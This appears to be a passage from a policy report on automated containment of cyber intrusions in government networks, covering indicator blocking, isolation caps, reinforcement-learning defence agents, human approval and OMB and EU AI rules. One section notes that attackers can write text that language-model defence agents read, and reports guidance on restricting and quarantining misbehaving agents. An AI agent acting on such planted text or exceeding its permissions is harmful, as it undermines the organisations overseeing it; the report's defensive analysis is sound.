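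The same test limits what the method can achieve. If the records are complete, an address that no machine on the network has contacted cannot belong to a server already controlling one of those machines. Blocking it may prevent an intrusion, but it will not contain an intruder already inside. A person still has to find out whether the few indicators that do appear in the records point to an intruder or to an essential service.

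A sharing organisation can do some of this work for its members. *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (Frick, 2021) describes tests that include the age of a domain, since a newly registered one is unlikely to be essential, and whether an address has served only one or two domains. Frick also marks an indicator as low regret if trusted analysts are confident that it is malicious. This departs from the paper's own definition of a low-regret action as one that is unlikely to disrupt operations even if the intelligence is wrong, because confidence raises p without reducing C.

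### The state and local pilot

CISA paid for a one-year pilot of the method on working government systems in Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Maricopa County. According to CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response*, the average time from first identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments, then offered the feed of indicators to its members nationwide. CISA also published 85 model workflows for other governments to adapt.

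Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that one state blocked 270,000 attacks from a source on the day it first appeared, and half a million over several days. Like other counts of blocked events, these totals could come largely from one machine that kept retrying.

The gain in speed is convincing, because attackers use many addresses for far less than three days. The evidence on safety is weaker. CISA describes a "near certainty" that the blocks will not disrupt operations, but neither its fact sheet nor the laboratory's announcement gives the number of wrongful blocks. Frick reports, also without figures, that reviewing blocks afterwards used analysts' time more efficiently than reviewing every indicator beforehand. The pilot tested shared indicators, so it is only indirect evidence about a learned detector that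 isolates machines because their behaviour looks unusual.

### Limits on what the software may do

Isolating a machine or disabling an account usually does some harm if the alarm is false, so it needs other safeguards. One is a time limit. The software might isolate an office computer for 15 minutes, then reconnect it unless an analyst extends the isolation. A false alarm at night then interrupts work for 15 minutes instead of a morning. But automatic reversal would also let a patient intruder back in. In its campaign, the FBI advises organisations to verify that systems are safe before restoring them, so an agency should allow automatic reversal only while the evidence remains weak.

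A cap on automatic isolation limits the damage from errors that affect many machines. If the software may isolate at most 20 office computers an hour without approval, a faulty model update costs about $40,000 in the first hour instead of shutting down the whole claims office. However, malware spreading to 500 machines would quickly exceed the cap, and an intruder could use it up by setting off alerts on 20 unimportant machines. The software should therefore call a person immediately when it reaches the cap, and the agency could reserve part of the cap for machines that hold sensitive data.

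A protected list names the machines and accounts that the software may never disconnect, such as login servers and dispatch systems. Intruders will want to reach those machines, so someone must be on call for alerts about them. The list also has to include whatever the protected systems depend on, because protecting a dispatch server does little good if the software can isolate the name server it uses.

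In a trial run, the software records the actions it would have taken but doesn't take them. Staff then check each proposed action and estimate the harm it would have caused. The trial has to be long, because even a month without a serious mistake is statistically compatible with a rate of one every ten days. It also cannot reveal how attackers would respond, or dependencies that show up only when a machine is actually isolated. Isolating a few machines during a planned exercise would help reveal those dependencies.

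Agencies can also use triggers that are more reliable than a detector's score, such as contact with decoys, which are fake files, accounts or machines that staff don't need to use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* reports CISA's view that decoys tend to produce alerts defenders can trust. Contact with a decoy could justify isolating an office computer, once the agency has excluded its own backup and scanning programs. Skilled intruders may avoid decoys, as the StealthCup teams seem to have done, so a lack of decoy alerts is only weak evidence that no one has broken in.

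Automatic containment takes skilled staff. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, which NSA (2025), Australia's cyber agency and others released jointly in May 2025, acknowledges that automated response can match the speed of automated attacks. However, it says SOAR is usually unsuitable for organisations that have no SIEM, have only just set one up, or lack an experienced security team. It recommends involving developers, who know how an action might affect in-house services, and lawyers, who can identify the regulatory consequences.

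Organisations with nobody on duty at night have the most to gain from automation but are often the least able to configure it. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Thomas and others want the federal government to help fund shared round-the-clock monitoring. Someone at the utility would still have to list in advance what is safe to disconnect.

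### Autonomous defence agents

Unlike a playbook, an autonomous defence agent chooses its own actions. Researchers have mostly trained such agents by reinforcement learning in simulated networks. At each step the agent receives signs of activity and picks an action, such as examining a machine, removing malware or restoring the machine from a clean copy. The simulator deducts points for damage, and over many thousands of runs the agent learns which choices lose the fewest points.

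The second CAGE Challenge, a public contest that defence researchers from five allied countries launched in 2022, used a simulated network of 13 machines. The defending agent lost 0.1 points for every step in which the intruder fully controlled an ordinary user's machine, 1 point for a server, and 10 points when the intruder disrupted the main operational server. It also lost 1 point each time it restored a machine.

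That flat charge is a problem for government use because it penalizes restoring a desktop as much as restoring the operational server, while the invented costs above for an office computer and a dispatch server differ by a factor of 2,500. An agent could score very well in the contest and still interrupt an essential service far too readily. Designers can change the scoring, but then they need realistic outage costs for every machine.

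Simulation also simplifies the effects of an action. In a simulator, restoring a server can take one step and always work. On a real network, it may take hours, fail because the backup is out of date, or break a program that nobody knew depended on the server. Simulated users are far more predictable than real staff, and an agent that trains against a few scripted attackers may learn to stop only those attackers. The agent cannot train on the live network from the start, because its early mistakes would cause real outages.

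Canale's detection methods only raised alerts, yet they still did far worse on real logs than in simulation. A sensible intermediate step is to test the agent on a network of virtual machines running real software, like the one Oak Ridge built for the Navy, where a restoration can actually fail. After that, the agent could propose actions on the live network without carrying them out.

Agents based on language models need less special training because they can already read logs and procedures, but they can misjudge what they read, and attackers can write some of that text. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the cyber and intelligence agencies of the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, under close monitoring and human oversight. One recommendation, as CISA summarises it,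 is to limit agents' autonomy by not giving them broad access to critical systems.

Technical permissions are a stronger limit than instructions. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Gary Barlet of Illumio tells agencies to restrict an agent's connections in the network itself rather than rely on its instructions as guardrails. John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT would give agents only temporary permissions for particular tasks. Appgate, another speaker's company, is developing a switch that automatically quarantines agents that behave abnormally. The switch is also an anomaly detector with automatic containment, so it will raise false alarms, and a false alarm during an attack could disable the defence.

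### Does human approval help?

Many officials and vendors want a person to approve risky actions. Chris Cardran of Splunk, for example, argues in MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* that people must stay in the loop because a response could itself do damage. But approval improves the decision only if the person can tell true alerts from false ones better than the software already has. The odds that an alert is true, meaning p / (1 − p), change as follows:

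odds after approval = odds before × (share of true alerts approved / share of false alerts approved)

Suppose half the alerts about the dispatch server are true. The duty officer has ten seconds and sees only the detector's score and summary, so they approve containment for 98% of the true alerts and 95% of the false ones. The share of containment actions that are correct rises from 50% without approval to 51% with it. Requiring approval therefore adds almost no protection against mistaken containment, while it delays the response and makes the officer answerable for it.

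To reach the 96% threshold from there, the officer would have to be 25 times as likely to approve a true alert as a false one. As a rough comparison, the analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested recognised true cases in 19 of 24 decisions and wrongly accepted false cases in at most 7 of 48, so they were at least 5.4 times as likely to accept a true alert as a false one. A ratio of 5.4 would raise 50% to about 84%, well short of 96%. Twelve analysts are too few for a precise ratio, but an officer with ten seconds and no other evidence would probably do worse than they did with several minutes and their usual tools.

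People can contain intrusions well when they have time and authority. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that a SOC contained CISA's testers early, which forced them to continue on the assumption that they had gained access.

A duty officer may also know more about the cost of an action than about the attack. The officer can find out whether a backup dispatch server is running or whether tonight's benefit payments have already gone out. Either fact could change C by millions of dollars. An approval screen should therefore show what the action will interrupt, along with evidence from a source other than the detector, such as the record of approved changes.

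For most machines, the better time for human judgement is before the alert or shortly after the action. An agency can decide in advance what the software may do to each kind of machine:

| Machine | What the software may do alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Office computer | Isolate it for 15 minutes, within the hourly cap | Whether to extend the isolation |
| Shared file server | Block outside addresses that nobody has used before | Whether to isolate the server |
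| Payments server | Pause new administrator logins, if a trial shows that payments continue | Whether to stop the payment run |
| Emergency dispatch server | Save evidence and call the duty officer | Any action that could interrupt calls, after checking the backup |

Each entry also needs a default action in case nobody answers. For an office computer, the software can contain it and keep trying to reach someone. For the dispatch server, the software should leave the service running and call the next person on the list, since an unanswered call does not make the attack more likely to be real.

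## What must agencies show about the reliability of these systems?

Once an agency has decided what its software may do to each kind of machine, it needs evidence that the software is reliable enough to do it. A US rule requires federal agencies to test and monitor AI that largely determines an action with serious effects on the public, but it sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum recall. The EU's AI Act excludes tools used only for cybersecurity from one of its strictest categories.

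### GAO's review at Homeland Security

Auditors have examined at least once how a US department manages AI for cybersecurity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started from DHS's first AI inventory, published in 2022. The inventory listed 21 uses of AI. The two for cybersecurity were tools that score shared threat information and check it for personal data.

In July 2023, after interviews and requests for documents, CISA staff told the auditors that the scoring tool was not AI. The DHS technology office said it had listed the tool because the tool fitted the broad legal definition of AI. The office had reviewed 79 proposed entries but left each part of DHS to judge whether its own systems were AI. CISA still describes the scoring tool as machine learning in its public catalogue.

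GAO then compared the personal-data tool with 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI. CISA had fully implemented four and partly implemented five. It had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether that data was reliable. The tool does not detect intrusions, so the result is evidence of how CISA manages AI, not of how well it detects attacks.

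GAO has closed all eight of its recommendations as implemented, after DHS took the last steps in January 2025. CISA now tracks the tool's rate of false detections, which are easy to count because analysts review each flag. It also tests the tool on sample names and numbers in various formats, which shows what the tool misses. CISA could measure an intrusion detector in the same two ways, using staged attacks instead of sample names and numbers.

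### What makes a use "high-impact"

The main US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB issued as memorandum M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. These effects include those on public safety, critical infrastructure, sensitive government information and access to critical government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

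The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements. It also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. It would therefore not apply if a signature match wrongly isolated a benefits server, even though claimants would lose the same service if a learned detector made that mistake. A playbook also consists of written rules, but the memorandum covers one that acts on a learned detector's score, because OMB includes functions that rely on AI.

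### Would automatic isolation qualify?

The table applies OMB's definition to several cases. In practice each agency classifies its own uses.

| What the software does | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates an office computer for 15 minutes | Not high-impact | The public service continues |
| Isolates the server that takes benefit applications | High-impact | Claimants lose access to a critical service |
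| Isolates an emergency dispatch server | High-impact | People may wait longer for help |
| Sends an alert to an analyst, who investigates | Probably not high-impact | The analyst's own evidence is the main basis for acting |
| Asks an officer to approve isolating the dispatch server within ten seconds | High-impact | The officer has little to go on except the detector's output |

The definition covers actions as well as decisions, so a detector can fall under it without making a decision about any claimant. Isolating the server shuts out every claimant at once. A very short outage may have no significant effect on an ordinary night, but it can in the last hour before a filing deadline.

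OMB also presumes that AI is high-impact in certain areas, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits. The benefits category seems aimed at AI that judges applicants or controls their access, so the general definition is a stronger basis for treating a detector that disconnects the website as high-impact.

In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024), the chief AI officer of DHS, applied similar reasoning to border surveillance towers. Hysen decided that the towers did not count as affecting rights or safety under an earlier memorandum, because agents reviewed every image alert. Hysen wrote that the assessment would change if the system sent out agents without human review of its flags. An agency removes the same kind of review when it lets a detector isolate servers automatically.

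The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies a lot of discretion over which uses count as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

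Friedler's test would be harder for agencies to evade, but it would also cover nearly every detector, including those whose mistakes only waste analysts' time. OMB's narrower test makes sense for intrusion detection as long as agencies are honest about how much their staff check. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS alone had 46 uses in the "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" category in January 2026, mostly because the department said the AI played a supporting role.

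### What follows from the label

Before an agency deploys a system for a high-impact use, it must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the expected benefits, the quality of the data, the possible harm and the costs. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

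After deployment, the agency must monitor performance and security and be able to detect changes in the system or its data. It must also train operators, arrange suitable human oversight and, when practicable, provide a fail-safe. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision should be able to get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal. If a wrongful isolation shuts out claimants, a telephone line and a promise to accept late claims would be a useful remedy.

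None of this bans automatic containment. In a footnote, OMB accepts that a safety mechanism may have to act without waiting for human approval. The agency must still decide how to oversee the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

The main weakness is that OMB does not specify what to measure. An agency could report only its detector's accuracy unless the reviewer asks for precision at a realistic base rate.

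Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the AI. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A security team could plausibly seek a waiver on the second ground by arguing that months of testing would leave the network exposed.

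DHS published its updated AI inventory in July, months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status without explanation and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. An agency could relabel an intrusion detection system's automatic isolation as a pilot in the same way.

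### Detectors in the newest inventory

At least one agency has classified an anomaly detector that acts automatically as high-impact. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the agency is the Department of Veterans Affairs and the system is "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", named for a company that sells network security products. The classification may be partly because the department runs hospitals, where disconnecting the wrong device could affect patients.

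The entry's name does not indicate whether "enforcement" means blocking a connection or isolating a machine, or how often the detector is wrong. Friedler told FedScoop that the department's 2025 inventory gives less detail on risk management than the 2024 one. The classification covers one product at one department, so it is not evidence of how other agencies classify detectors that only raise alerts.

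Agencies don't have to list many of those detectors individually, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them report all their AI for managing security controls as a single item, unless a use is high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 53 cybersecurity uses among 3,611 entries, but agencies probably run far more.

DHS has also merged entries. Hysen reported in December 2024 that CISA had combined its SIEM alerting models and network anomaly alerting into one use. CISA's catalogue still lists the log and EINSTEIN projects separately, another sign that it is out of date.

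Of the 445 high-impact uses that AI Analytics counted, 45 had completed testing before deployment, 82 had testing in progress, and 318 had no answer recorded. OMB required answers only for fully deployed uses, and many entries are pilots or still in development, so a blank is not necessarily a lapse. But even a complete inventory would provide little information about reliability, because the question on testing is multiple choice and an agency can answer it without giving an error rate.

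### The EU's exemption for cybersecurity components

The EU's AI Act treats safety components as high-risk if they are used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties for high-risk systems include declaring accuracy, logging events automatically and making human oversight possible, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a vendor could avoid these duties even if its detector can disconnect the computer that controls a waterworks' pumps.

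There are good reasons for the exemption. An intrusion detector protects computers rather than protecting people directly, as a water pressure monitor does. Attackers change their methods quickly, and requiring a formal assessment before each major change to a detector could leave a utility with an outdated one. Other EU laws already set cybersecurity duties for operators of essential services and makers of digital products.

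However, the exemption depends on a component's purpose, regardless of the harm its failure could cause. The Act's own definition of a safety component includes one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, and a detector that wrongly isolates a pump controller could endanger either.

The vendor would say that such a detector still serves "solely" cybersecurity because that is the only reason it disconnects anything, and this is the more natural reading of the recital. A lawyer might disagree, or argue that a recital cannot override the definition. A narrower exemption would be better. It could cover software that raises alerts but exclude automatic actions that can stop an essential service. Even that would probably not help people who depend on a benefits website, because this category covers infrastructure and not public services in general.

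### NIST's profile and British requirements

In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile and planned a fuller draft for 2026. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Machine-learning detectors fall under using AI for defence. The profile is guidance, so agencies can use it to prepare questions for vendors but cannot use it to make them disclose error rates.

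British government departments have their critical systems assessed under the GovAssure scheme, which uses the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. Under the framework, organisations should monitor their systems and reliably identify signs of an incident, but it sets no numerical error rate for detection tools.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A detector that only alerts analysts would probably fall outside it. The case for including one that automatically blocks citizens is stronger, although departments can withhold details for security reasons.

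### What to demand from a vendor

An agency can use a contract to get evidence from a vendor even when no rule obliges the vendor to provide it. The table separates what M-25-21 requires of the agency for a high-impact use from what is only good practice.

| Evidence | Required by M-25-21 | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on the agency's own traffic | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, with no set measure | False alerts and wrongful containments per day, at the threshold the agency will use |
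| Results on missed attacks | Nothing specific | Recall on staged attacks that the vendor did not know in advance, with a list of every miss |
| Notice of model updates | Monitoring that can detect changes, and a plan for reassessment after significant ones | Notice from the vendor before an update, with time to compare the two versions |
| Logs of automatic actions | Documentation of the system and its use, and traceability where possible | A record of every action, the score and model version behind it, and when staff reversed it |

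For other uses, M-25-21 only encourages agencies to document a product's limits, test it in real-world conditions and keep evaluating it after they sign the contract. The White House (2025) released a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which an agency should also check before treating an item in the last column as optional.

If an agency cannot inspect the vendor's model, OMB allows it to query the product and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and receive the results. The first option is better for a detector, because a vendor that has the test data could tune the product to it. OMB encourages agencies to check for such tuning. It also advises them to write contracts that stop vendors from using government data without permission to improve commercial products, which is especially important when the data is citizens' network traffic.

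The contract should specify the size of the test as well as the measure. A detector that finds all 20 staged intrusions could still miss up to about one in seven in the long run, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the test resembles later use, so a vendor's perfect score on a few familiar attacks is much weaker evidence.

Advance notice of updates is harder to negotiate. Some vendors change their detectors very often, and delaying every change could leave computers exposed to new malware. A workable compromise would allow immediate updates that affect only alerts, but require notice and a trial on a few machines before a new model can trigger containment.

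Agencies already have to plan their logging under M-26-14 and could include automatic actions in that plan. For each action, they should record which service stopped, for how long, and whether an investigation confirmed the attack. After a year, an agency could use these records to measure the disruption caused by a wrongful isolation instead of guessing, and adjust the threshold for each kind of machine.
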